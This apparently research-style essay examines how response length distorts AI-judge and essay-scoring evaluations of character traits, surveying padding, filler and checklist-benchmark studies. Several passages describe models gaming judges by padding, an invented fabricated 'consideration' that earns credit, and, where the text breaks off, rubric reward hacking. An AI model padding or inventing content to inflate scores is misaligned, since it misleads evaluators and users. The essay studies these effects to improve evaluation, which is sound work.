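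The closest parallel in essay scoring is a study in which ETS researchers asked students and teachers to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flag such essays. Attali and Burstein write that e-rater 2.0 does not score the essays it flags. But the researchers had to see the tricks before they could build flags for them, and a model in training can find new ones faster than people can list them.

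The judge's length preference can matter even when training doesn't use its scores. In *Open Character Training*, where the teacher is also the judge, the students could pick up its preferred length without anyone trying to raise their scores. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest trait score is also selecting for whatever the judge favors, including length. An added-variance test on the original model's responses is weak evidence about the version the developer keeps, so the developer would have to repeat the test on that version with new human ratings.

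## When is length part of the trait, and when is it a distortion?

Researchers who study essay scoring never settled whether length should count toward the score. For a trained model, the answer depends on why its responses got longer. The added length reflects a change in character if the model has learned to consider more of the people a decision affects and needs extra sentences to mention them. If it has instead learned that long answers score well, and makes the same point twice, the added length distorts the score.

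### How training reaches the score

Write T for training, S for substance, L for length and Y for the trait score, with an arrow meaning "changes". Training can then raise the score in three ways:

- T → S → Y. The model makes a better point, and the judge rewards the point.
- T → S → L → Y. The model has more to say and needs more words to say it, and the judge rewards the extra words as well.
- T → L → Y. The model pads its response, and the judge rewards the padding.

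A judge can legitimately score a response higher for making a better point, but rewarding padding distorts the score. The hard case is a response that is longer because it says more, since the judge may reward the point and then also reward the length.

### Total gain, equal-length effect and padding effect

Suppose a judge gives 8 points for each relevant consideration in a response, plus 1 point for every 20 words of any kind. Each consideration takes 40 words to state, and all other words are padding. Before training, a model usually names two considerations in 100 words. After training, it names four in 240.

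| Response | Considerations | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, usual length | 2 | 100 | 21 |
| New model, usual length | 4 | 240 | 44 |
| Old model at 240 words | 3 | 240 | 36 |
| New model without its extra padding | 4 | 180 | 41 |

The total gain is the difference between the models' scores when both write as they normally do, here 44 − 21 = 23 points.

The equal-length effect is 44 − 36 = 8 points. To measure it, the developer has to get 240-word responses from the old model, either by asking for them or by selecting its longest ones. These longer responses include a third consideration, so the new model's responses include only one more.

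The padding effect is the change in score when only the amount of padding changes. The new model writes 60 more words of padding than the old one, which raises its score by 44 − 41 = 3 points.

The last two figures add up to 11, which is 12 points short of 23. Of those 12 points, 8 are for a consideration that the old model includes only in longer responses than usual. The judge gave the other 4 for the 80 words needed to state the two new considerations.

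A developer who reports a gain of 23 points counts padding as improvement. The problem can be much worse than in this example, because a model that learned only to add 200 useless words would gain 10 points. But reporting 8 points leaves out a real improvement, because users get the responses that a model normally writes, and the old model's responses normally included two considerations.

The equal-length effect also depends on the length the developer picks. At 100 words, the new model has room for only two considerations, so it scores 21, the same as the old model, and the effect is zero.

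The padding effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires changing a response's length and nothing else. *RATE* (2024) approximates this for reward models, which developers train to predict the responses people prefer. A language model rewrites an answer to be longer or shorter, with the instruction to "change nothing else". Rewriting tends to alter other things too, so the method then rewrites the new version back and compares the two rewrites. Adding the second rewrite changed the estimates considerably. But if the rewriter lengthens an answer by adding a new example, it adds substance, and the estimate no longer measures the effect of padding.

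### Why holding length fixed can remove a real gain

A confounder is something outside the training that affects both length and score, and researchers normally want to remove its influence. A mediator is something that training changes and that then changes the score, so removing its influence removes part of the training's effect.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats length as a mediator. The researchers gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist, and had a judge score the responses from 1 to 5 using checklists. Like training, assigning a role in a prompt changes both what a model writes and how much.

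The role lengthened responses most in the Qwen models, where it raised the score for expert depth by 0.965 points. The gain was 0.459 among pairs of responses with similar lengths (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2) and 0.357 after adjusting for length by regression. For procedural fidelity, which measures whether the response is complete and usable, the total gain was 0.687, and the same two methods gave 0.225 and 0.205. These smaller gains show that the role did more than lengthen the responses, but they don't show that the rest of the total gain was spurious.

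Keeping only pairs of similar length also changes which tasks are included. In one task, the model refused to write a medical case study when it had no role, but wrote a detailed one in the role of a medical researcher. Its scores for expert depth and procedural fidelity both rose from 1 to 5. A refusal is usually much shorter than a case study, so matching by length would probably exclude one of the clearest changes in behavior.

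The same problem arises when training shortens responses. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write in a plainer style with fewer lists. The median response fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When users asked about investments, the new model also gave standard warnings, such as the risk of losing their principal, about 22 percentage points less often.

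When Han adjusted for length by regression, the sign of the effect flipped, which made the new, terser model appear more forthcoming. Han discarded this result because the training itself had changed the length of the answers. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. The new model gave the warnings 3 to 5 points less often at 400 and 800 characters, but there was no reliable difference at 100 and 200.

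So most of the drop came from writing less, but a customer who gets a short answer with no warning is still uninformed. Han trained a further version to include the warnings, and it gave them 60 to 82 points more often than the original at every assigned length. Warnings need some words, but a model can learn to fit them into a short answer. However, Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced the responses in the disclosure tests.

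### How the prompt can link length and score

Prompt difficulty confounds the relationship between length and score. Suppose a model answers simple questions in 50 words and scores 30 for reflectiveness, because there is little to reflect on, and answers moral dilemmas in 250 words and scores 70. Assume that making any of these answers longer or shorter wouldn't change its score. Across all the answers, the score still rises by 0.2 points per word. If training then adds 100 words to every response, a developer who uses this slope to correct for length will subtract 20 points, even though the added words didn't raise the scores.

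Difficulty can also push scores down. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that models failed on accuracy and harmlessness much more often when the description of a patient's case was long. If hard cases also lead to long answers, answer length will appear to lower scores even where it has no effect.

Developers can avoid this by comparing answers to the same prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did so for medical questions, and also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rise of 0.59 in its rubric score and 1.31 places in its rank. Question difficulty can't explain this, because the answers being compared were to the same question, but the longer answers may have been better.

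Mixing different kinds of prompts can hide a link between length and score as well as create one. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), judges scored 1,200 responses from Gemini models for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. Longer responses scored as slightly more sycophantic overall, with a rank correlation of .18. The correlation was .55 for prompts where the user claims authority and −.16 for prompts where the user wants their ego flattered, so a single length slope for the whole set would describe neither category.

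### Can judged quality be split into two parts?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's preference has two components:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the response. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of varied content in a response given the instruction. On this account, length influences judges mainly because longer responses contain more information.

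The researchers had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in different ways, then had it compare these answers with its ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Answers that repeated the same text three times were three times as long but no more informative, and they won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their information mass was about the same as that of the ordinary answers. The win rate was 16% when the researchers asked for brief answers and 66% when they asked for detailed ones. Human raters gave similar results, 11% and 62%.

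This is good evidence that GPT-4's judgments did not depend only on length, but weaker evidence for the split itself. Answers averaging 708 words won 71% of comparisons, but those averaging 913 words won only 67%. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent, which would mean that desirability does depend on length.

The split does not work well for reflectiveness. In the dilemma about the colleague's false hours, the useful 60-word paragraph pointed out a risk to the woman herself. This counts as information mass because it is new information, but it also made the answer more reflective. A method that removes everything related to information mass would remove much of the trait.

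Entropy may also miss the kind of padding that matters most here. The long answer was padded with reworded versions of earlier points rather than exact copies, so an entropy measure could count some of the padding as new content. The copy-and-paste test doesn't check for this.

Value-grounding fits somewhat better. The short answer based its advice on the idea that the woman owed her friend "the chance to put things right", and a second paragraph about friendship wouldn't have grounded that advice any more firmly. Value-grounding is thus closer to desirability, which doesn't grow with length. But when two values conflict, a response needs more words because it has to explain which one gives way and why.

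Even for general helpfulness, nobody knows how strong the link between length and preference ought to be. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the link from reward models, but leaves open whether people's real preferences are related to length. They may be, since thorough explanations tend to be long.

### Do more reflective people write more?

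If more reflective responses tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge's reflectiveness scores should rise somewhat with length. Checking whether they are longer requires a measure of reflection that doesn't come from reading the text, because readers may reward length.

In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) asked 473 adults in Britain and the United States to write what they would do in two situations, and why. In one, a friend sends reviews alleging food poisoning three hours before a birthday dinner. In the other, a doctor with a large online following warns against a drug that the participant's own doctor has prescribed. The researchers asked for at least 150 words, or four sentences, about each. Afterwards the participants attempted four new trick puzzles, on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong.

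People who solved more of the puzzles wrote slightly more. The correlation was .179 (95% confidence interval .090 to .265), which accounts for about 3% of the variance. Each extra puzzle solved went with about 16 more words across the two responses, so the predicted difference between solving all four and solving none is 63 words. Four puzzles measure reflection imprecisely, which weakens the correlation. A standard correction using the paper's reported reliability would raise it to about .24.

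The analysis of length has no controls, so it doesn't adjust for conscientiousness, education or age. People who take a paid survey seriously may try harder at both the puzzles and the writing. The minimum length may also have made people write more when they would have written very little, which would narrow the differences in length and make the link look weaker than it is.

The content of the responses differed too. The odds that a participant planned to phone the restaurant rose by 52% with each extra puzzle solved, and the odds of planning to consult regulators, journals or official guidance about the drug rose by 33%. Participants who solved more puzzles also expressed worry about the drug more often. But they didn't reach different decisions or use more words that a standard dictionary classes as showing insight.

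Longer responses were more likely to mention each kind of check that Weatherhead and colleagues counted. None of their models included word count, so we can't tell whether reflective people planned more checks than other people who wrote as much. Adding word count would not settle the question, because describing a check takes words.

The participants also answered an older set of four puzzles, which many had seen before. Those who did better on this set also wrote more, by about 20 words per puzzle after adjusting for how many of the puzzles they had seen. But they were not reliably more likely to plan any of the checks or to voice worry. This fits the view that people can write more without showing more reflection, though it is only suggestive because the paper doesn't directly test the difference between the two sets.

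Janssen, Schick and colleagues (2024), in *Reflect to interact*, also found that longer texts scored higher for reflection. They asked 114 medical students to write about what they had learned from videos of doctors talking to patients, with at least 500 characters per answer. Trained raters scored the depth of reflection from 0 to 18, so the correlation could partly come from raters preferring longer texts, as with essays.

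The puzzle result suggests roughly how strong a legitimate link between length and reflectiveness might be. If a judge's reflectiveness scores correlate with length at well above .2, the reflective disposition that such puzzles measure probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. The comparison is loose because a disposition measured by puzzles differs from the reflection visible in one response, and because the puzzle result comes from survey participants rather than language models.

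### Traits that favor fewer words

A response shows restraint largely by leaving things out, unlike reflectiveness, which depends on what the response includes. Sycophancy is a failure of restraint, and *The Granularity Gap* gives two possible reasons why longer responses usually scored as more sycophantic. The judges may have reacted to length itself, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise takes words. On prompts that invited flattery of the user's ego, however, the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. This is evidence that length wasn't the only influence on the scores, though judges could still have reacted to it on other prompts.

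Extra words also give a model more chances to invent things. Ji and colleagues scored responses for avoiding unsupported specifics, such as made-up references. In the Qwen models, assigning a role lowered this score by 0.06 points, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to almost nothing (0.009). The adjusted figure would be a poor guide for users, because a false reference does the same harm whether or not a longer response made it more likely. The role also made all eight models worse at following explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points, but length explained very little of that decline.

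Candour can favour either brevity or length. A model that puts unwelcome news in its first sentence is more candid than one that puts it after three paragraphs of reassurance. But being candid about risks means mentioning them, and Han's terse model often didn't. A developer who scores candour therefore has to decide whether it means directness, disclosure or both before deciding how to treat length.

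Some traits may not involve length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of trust in conversational AI, making an assistant warmer did not change the length of its answers. If this were also true of a trained model, its total gain and its equal-length effect would be about the same, and the developer would have little to correct.

The role of length can vary between items in the same evaluation. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) examined fictional patient descriptions that a model wrote with or without a structured plan of the patient's thinking. For the items on the patient's appraisals and strategies, more than 90% of the plan's effect remained after the researchers adjusted for word count. For the item on threat, the effect collapsed when they compared descriptions of similar length. A single length correction for the whole evaluation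 would therefore be too strong for some items or too weak for others.

At the far end, some traits include brevity. The nonchalant character's constitution, for example, calls for concise replies, so comparing the old and new models at equal length would leave out part of what the developer was trying to train.

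## Do language-model judges reward length for its own sake?

Some early judges clearly rewarded length for its own sake. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made the method popular, tested this on 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model each preferred the repetitive answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2 (9%).

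Even in 2023, the strongest judge rarely rated the padded answers higher in this test, yet researchers often cite the test as evidence that judges favor long answers. Repeating a list is also a crude way to pad. A model that has become wordier through character training is more likely to elaborate on its points than to list them twice. Later studies with subtler padding and more judges find that some judges favor padded answers and others don't.

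### Filler and truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on two sets of paired answers. For one set, the filler pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions (on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions), then expanded each in a way meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, a change in length close to that in the invented dilemma about the colleague's false hours. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. It runs from +1 (always the longer) to −1 (always the shorter), and a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0.

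For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik took thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each off at the end of a sentence, about 40% of the way through. The longer answer in each of these pairs is more complete, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers it.

The truncation pairs alone can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, because the full answer is both longer and more complete. The filler pairs alone are also ambiguous, because a judge that shows no preference on them may be discounting the filler or may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. The two scores are more informative together. A judge that simply rewards length would score near +1 on filler and 1.00 on truncation. One that rewards completeness and ignores length would score about 0 on filler and 1.00 on truncation, and one that responds to neither would score about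 0 and 0.5.

| Judge | Filler, plain prompt | Filler, with reasoning | Filler, with reasoning and rubric | Truncation, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

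With a plain prompt, all five judges nearly always recognized the complete answer. Llama and the two Gemini models also tended to favor the longer answer when the extra words were mostly filler. GPT-4o and Claude did not, and their scores were close to those of a judge that rewards completeness and ignores length.

Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it dislikes length, because it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. If it called ties as often as it did on ordinary chat answers (24% of the time), it chose the shorter answer 22 times and the longer one 16 times, which could easily happen by chance. A similar calculation suggests that the preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are too strong to be chance, while Gemini Flash's is borderline.

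In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was longer. That is the right way to measure a preference for length, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a judge that always chose the expanded version, whatever its length, would score +0.36, not far below Llama and Gemini Pro. The added text may also have been useful. Elaboration can improve a 64-word answer to a coding question even if it adds no new facts, and nobody asked people whether the expanded answers were better.

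Soumik's list of main claims still gives a negative score for every model, but the corrected figures in the paper's table contradict this. The claim comes from an early analysis that looked at the position the judge chose without checking which answer was longer. The tests date from April to June 2025, so they cover none of the judges released since.

### Asking the judge to reason

Researchers commonly try to improve a judge by having it reason step by step before choosing, or by giving it a rubric. In Soumik's tests, neither made the judges less inclined to pick the longer answer. With reasoning, GPT-4o's preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Soumik also combined reasoning with a five-part rubric and ran each comparison in both orders, calling a tie if the verdict changed. With this procedure, four of the five judges favored the longer answer more than they did with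 the plain prompt.

The rubric covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. Completeness and depth are easier to show in more words, so the rubric may have given judges a reason to credit the filler. But reasoning alone had a similar effect on GPT-4o, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation. A judge that writes out the merits of each answer may find more to write about the longer one.

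The combined procedure also raised agreement with human choices for four of the five judges. On 400 comparisons of chat answers, Claude's agreement rose from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71%, while GPT-4o's rose by less than a percentage point. All four judges had also developed a stronger preference for the longer answer. Agreement fell by half a percentage point for Gemini Pro, the only judge whose preference for the longer answer had weakened. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer can't take better agreement with people as a sign that length influences a judge less.

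This matters for character scores because EigenBench has judges write a reflection on each response before choosing. Soumik's results suggest this step could make some judges more likely to favor the longer response.

Formatting affected most judges more than length did. Soumik gave them the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type). On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The preference was weakest for creative writing, where Claude showed none. Long model answers often have more headings and lists than short ones, so a length slope estimated from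 ordinary answers may partly measure a preference for formatting.

### Do judges follow length more than people do?

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly compared language-model judges with people. They studied AI models that hold spoken conversations, so length here means seconds of speech. People and three language-model judges listened to or read pairs of replies and chose the better one. The researchers subtracted the share of choices that went to the shorter reply from the share that went to the longer one.

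| Who chose | Longer reply preferred | Shorter reply preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 points |

Du and colleagues write that judges overvalue length substantially more than people do, citing the 17.3 points. That figure comes from only one of the three judges, Qwen, and even Qwen's gap from people is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for preferring the longer reply overlap, at 53.6% to 59.3% for people and 56.7% to 60.6% for Qwen. GPT-4o favored length about as much as people did, and Gemini favored it clearly less. Gemini also agreed most with people overall.

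Nobody held the content of these replies constant, so the longer reply may often have been the better one, which would give both people and judges good reason to prefer it. Du and colleagues also found that very short replies scored badly, and that beyond some minimum length the extra words added little. Still, whatever led people to choose longer replies influenced these judges about as much or less.

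Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the strongest preferences for length in Soumik's filler test and the weakest in this one. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's length preference in one study holds for another task.

### Verbosity, elaboration and depth

A judge may prefer a longer response for its extra words or for its extra depth. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant data from 21 judges, which chose a winner in each of 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Separately, each judge compared the two responses on 87 attributes, including verbosity, elaboration and depth, deciding only which response had more of one attribute at a time. The judges made each attribute comparison with the responses in both orders, and the researchers used an answer only if it stayed the same.

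Judges easily recognized verbosity. In their main analysis of 19 judges, Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges disagreed about which response was better. The two still agreed on which was more verbose in 96% of the usable comparisons, the highest figure for any attribute. So differences in how much judges favor long responses probably don't come from differences in how they perceive length.

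The paper has two sets of figures on how much verbosity matters, and they measure different things. One set compares attributes of the responses with the datasets' own labels, which record the preferred response and come from people, an AI grader or a benchmark. "Accuracy" is how often we would match the label by always picking the response with more of an attribute. It is 58.7% for verbosity, 64.7% for either more elaboration or more depth, and 78.8% for a more correct final answer. "Strength" is the distance from 50%, the result of guessing, and "coverage" is the share of pairs in which judges gave a consistent answer about the attribute.

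Depth therefore predicts the labels better than verbosity does. But these figures describe which responses the labels favor, and the judges may favor different ones. The figures also vary widely between datasets, partly because of how each dataset's creators chose the pairs. Picking the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from an AI grader, but only 27% in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark.

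The second set of figures concerns the judges' own verdicts. For each judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that used the judge's answers on the 87 attributes to predict which response the judge would choose. The model gave each attribute a weight. They divided each weight by the judge's average weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, and averaged the results over all 21 judges. An attribute of average importance therefore scores about 1.

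Verbosity has a weight of 0.795, elaboration 0.494 and depth 0.271, the lowest of all 87 attributes. Each weight measures only what an attribute adds once the other 86 are known, like the added-variance test for essay scoring, so these figures don't show that judges care three times as much about wordiness as about depth. Depth overlaps with other attributes, including explanatory depth, detail level, informativeness and insightfulness. If two attributes nearly always favor the same response, the regression can split the weight between them or give most of it to one. Insightfulness has a weight of 1.356 and informativeness 1.002, so some of the weight for depth probably went to them.

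The verbosity figure also doesn't show whether judges reward or penalize wordiness, since equally strong preferences either way add the same amount to the average. The judges' verbosity weights differ from one another about 3.6 times as much as estimation error alone would produce, which fits Soumik's finding that some judges favor filler and others don't. The conciseness figure is higher, at 1.285, but it also doesn't show which way judges lean.

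These results make it unlikely that length dominates the verdicts of most judges. Harmfulness scores 5.373 and correctness of the final answer scores 3.944, while verbosity scores below average. On questions with no correct answer, such as most moral dilemmas, the judge can't rely on correctness, so length could matter more than it does across the whole collection.

### Does the extra content have to be right?

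Hu and colleagues proposed that judges favor long answers mainly because they contain more information. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that this can happen even when the information is wrong. They studied judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the picture doesn't show. One answer acknowledges this, while the other invents a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the name isn't shown.

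The researchers had GPT-4o decide which of the two answers was more informative, without seeing the picture. They then measured how often each judge agreed with people when people preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. On one set of questions, making the two answers equal in length reduced the gap between these rates from 59 to 44.6 percentage points for GPT-4o as judge, and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

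About three-quarters of GPT-4o's gap, and slightly more of Gemini's, remained after the difference in length was gone. Zou and colleagues conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because questions on which the less informative answer is right may be harder, which would produce a gap even in a judge with no preference for informative answers.

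If they are right, a judge that ignored length could still reward a response for sounding substantial. In the dilemma, a model could write that many carers in the friend's position face disciplinary hearings, and a judge might credit this as a further consideration whether or not it was true. Under the definition used here, that sentence isn't padding if it makes the response seem more reflective, but few developers would want to train a model to write it.

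Judges may also favor informative answers because they are following instructions. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote, which many later evaluators copied, lists "helpfulness, relevance, depth, and level of detail" among the qualities to consider. It also includes an instruction not to let length affect the decision. Detail usually takes more words, so a judge that rewards detail will tend to favor longer answers even if it ignores length itself. Some of what researchers call length bias may therefore come from following the prompt.

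### When language models mark essays

Human raters' marks often correlate strongly with essay length. Language models learn from text that people wrote and preferred, so we might expect their marks to do the same. In two studies from 2026, people and models marked the same essays, so we can compare them directly.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models mark the same 1,000 essays from 1 to 6 using the official rubric. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Length had a rank correlation of .73 with the human marks. Its correlation with the models' marks was lower, with a median of .42 and a maximum of .51.

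Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, got a similar result on the same collection with Llama 3.1 70B, but not on two collections of essays by learners of English.

| Essays | What the marks covered | Human marks and length | Model marks and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (Rangel and Davalos) | Overall quality | .73 | .42 (median of 18 models) |
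| ASAP 2.0 (Kucia and colleagues) | Overall quality | .71 | .47 |
| DREsS | Content, organization, language | .37 | .39 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion and five aspects of language | .18 | .33 |

The correlation between length and score ranges from .18 to .73 for human raters, but only from .33 to .47 for models. So whether models seem to give length too much or too little weight depends mostly on which people we compare them with. Rangel and Davalos found the same pattern within ASAP 2.0. Across its seven essay questions, the correlation between human marks and length ranged from .58 to .80, while the models' marks correlated with length about equally on all seven. The models agreed best with people on the questions where human marks correlated least with length.

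Kucia and colleagues think the ASAP result shows a strength of the model, that it avoids the human tendency to confuse length with quality. This assumes the human raters were wrong, but the raters may have been rewarding development that the model missed.

Rangel and Davalos offer some evidence that the models' scores left out something the raters valued. They used 100 human-marked essays to learn how to convert essay length, model scores, or both into marks from 1 to 6, then measured agreement with human marks on the remaining essays. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, length alone reached .688, and the average score of the three best models reached .621. Combining the two reached .758, about the same as the agreement between two human raters (.745). Length thus provided much of the information about human marks that the models' scores lacked, but this doesn't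 show that human marks should depend on length.

The models' low correlations may also come partly from their coarse use of the scale. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 to 97% of essays, compared with 85% for people. When nearly all essays get one of three marks, those marks will correlate less with anything, including length. The narrow range could also explain the paper's finding that the typical model overrated the shortest fifth of essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. A model that gave every essay a 3 would show the same pattern, because people gave the shortest essays an average of 1.9 and the longest 4.1.

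The ELLIPSE result is the least reassuring for character scores, because judges there marked each trait separately. Human marks barely correlated with length, as we would expect for traits such as grammar and vocabulary, but the model's marks correlated with it more strongly. The model gave all six marks in one reply, so a general impression of each essay may have influenced them all. The same might happen when a judge rates reflectiveness, honesty and warmth together.

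### Why might essays and chat responses differ?

Rangel and Davalos say the models' weak response to essay length is the opposite of the verbosity bias researchers report in judges of chat responses. The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks differ in several ways.

The essay models gave each text a mark, while most studies of chat judges use paired choices. Suppose padding raises a judge's estimate of an essay from 3.1 to 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both versions round to a mark of 3, but the padded one wins a paired choice. A small preference for length can therefore disappear when marks are rounded and still decide a close comparison. Ratings of character often use a scale from 0 to 100, where rounding hides less of the preference.

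The quality of the extra words matters too. The trainee teachers marked down long, weak essays, and language models may do the same because a longer text contains more mistakes, which they mark harshly. On ELLIPSE, Llama's marks for grammar and for conventions such as punctuation were each about one point below the human marks on a five-point scale. Chat models make few such mistakes, so their longer responses lose few marks this way.

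The texts also differ in length. The median essay in ASAP 2.0 has 345 words, while Soumik's filler pairs compare answers of about 64 and 178 words. If a judge rewards extra words until a text seems complete, it will respond strongly to the difference between 64 and 178 words and only weakly to the difference between 345 and 460. Most research on judges uses fairly short responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven widely used tests of judges, with average response lengths of 94 to 446 tokens, or very roughly 70 to 330 words. Many answers to a personal dilemma would fall in that range.

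Finally, the essay studies report correlations across texts by different students. A judge whose marks showed no such correlation could still score a padded version of a given essay higher than the original. Developers need to know how a judge's scores change when the same model writes more without adding substance, and Soumik's filler test comes closer to measuring that.

None of these studies asked judges about reflectiveness or value-grounding. A developer could adapt Soumik's method by adding filler to some responses from the model being trained, cutting others short, and giving the judge each original and its altered version with the trait question it will use. For the dilemma, the filler pair would be the 140-word answer with and without its final 100 words, and the truncation pair would be the same answer with and without the paragraph about the woman's own risk. A judge that prefers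 the longer version in both pairs is rewarding at least some words that add nothing to the trait.

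## How does length enter scores for moral reasoning, reflection and empathy?

Developers have few published tests of reflectiveness or value-grounding to copy. The closest are benchmarks of moral reasoning, and two recent ones score answers with checklists. On a checklist, a response earns credit for making more points, which usually takes more words, but not for repetition.

### What MoReBench counts

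*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about 59% of them, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend made to show they care. In the rest, an AI system has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine.

The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the benchmark scores the reasoning and not the decision. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a separate checklist for each dilemma. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. About 39% of the criteria test whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions, and 24% test whether it explains how those considerations relate to one another. These two groups come close to measuring reflectiveness. The rest cover helpful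 advice (16%), clear reasoning (13%) and avoiding harmful advice (8%).

Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight between −3 and 3, with negative weights for things to avoid. Only 8.7% of the criteria have negative weights, so a typical dilemma has about 21 things to include and two to avoid. A response earns a criterion's weight by including what it should or leaving out what it shouldn't, and its score is the share of the total weight that it earns. The judge is GPT-oss-120b, an open model that came second to GPT-5 in agreement with human experts but cost about 80 times less to run.

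The judge mainly reads the model's thinking trace, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Companies that keep these traces private tend to release only a summary, so the judge scores the summary for their models.

### How extra points earn credit

A model can raise its score by writing more, even if some of what it adds is wrong. Suppose the scoring for a dilemma lists 21 things to include and two mistakes to avoid, all with the same weight (the example is invented, but the proportions are typical). A short answer that includes eight of the 21 and avoids both mistakes earns 10 of 23 points, or 43%. If the model then adds a paragraph that includes three more of the 21 but makes one of the mistakes, the answer earns 12 of 23, or 52%.

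The real weights make little difference to this. Most negative criteria have the heaviest weight, but on a typical dilemma, meeting one still lowers the score by only about 6 points out of 100, roughly as much as a model gains by including one critically important consideration.

The extra considerations may add substance, since someone facing a dilemma is often better off with 11 relevant points than with eight. But a model could also score well by mentioning everything that might matter without working out what does matter.

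Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that wordier models have more chances to meet the criteria, and they suspect this is why smaller models outscored the largest one in all five model families. The smallest model scored highest in three families, and a mid-sized one did in the other two. They suggest that small models have to write out steps that large models can take without writing them down, and that some of those steps meet criteria. After they corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. This fits their explanation, but their correction divides by length, so it would favor a terse model regardless of why it was terse.

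To test the checklists on human writing as well, six experts wrote weak, middling and strong reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, aiming for about 500 words each time. The judge's scores separated the three levels. Because the target length was the same, length can't explain most of that difference, so the checklists do measure something besides length. The test was easy, though, because the experts wrote the weak versions badly on purpose. It also doesn't show how many points a strong 500-word text would gain if it were expanded to 1,000 words.

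### What happens when a model trains on a checklist?

We can see how checklists and length interact by following one model as its responses get longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge marked each answer against a checklist for that question. Training then made high-scoring answers more probable.

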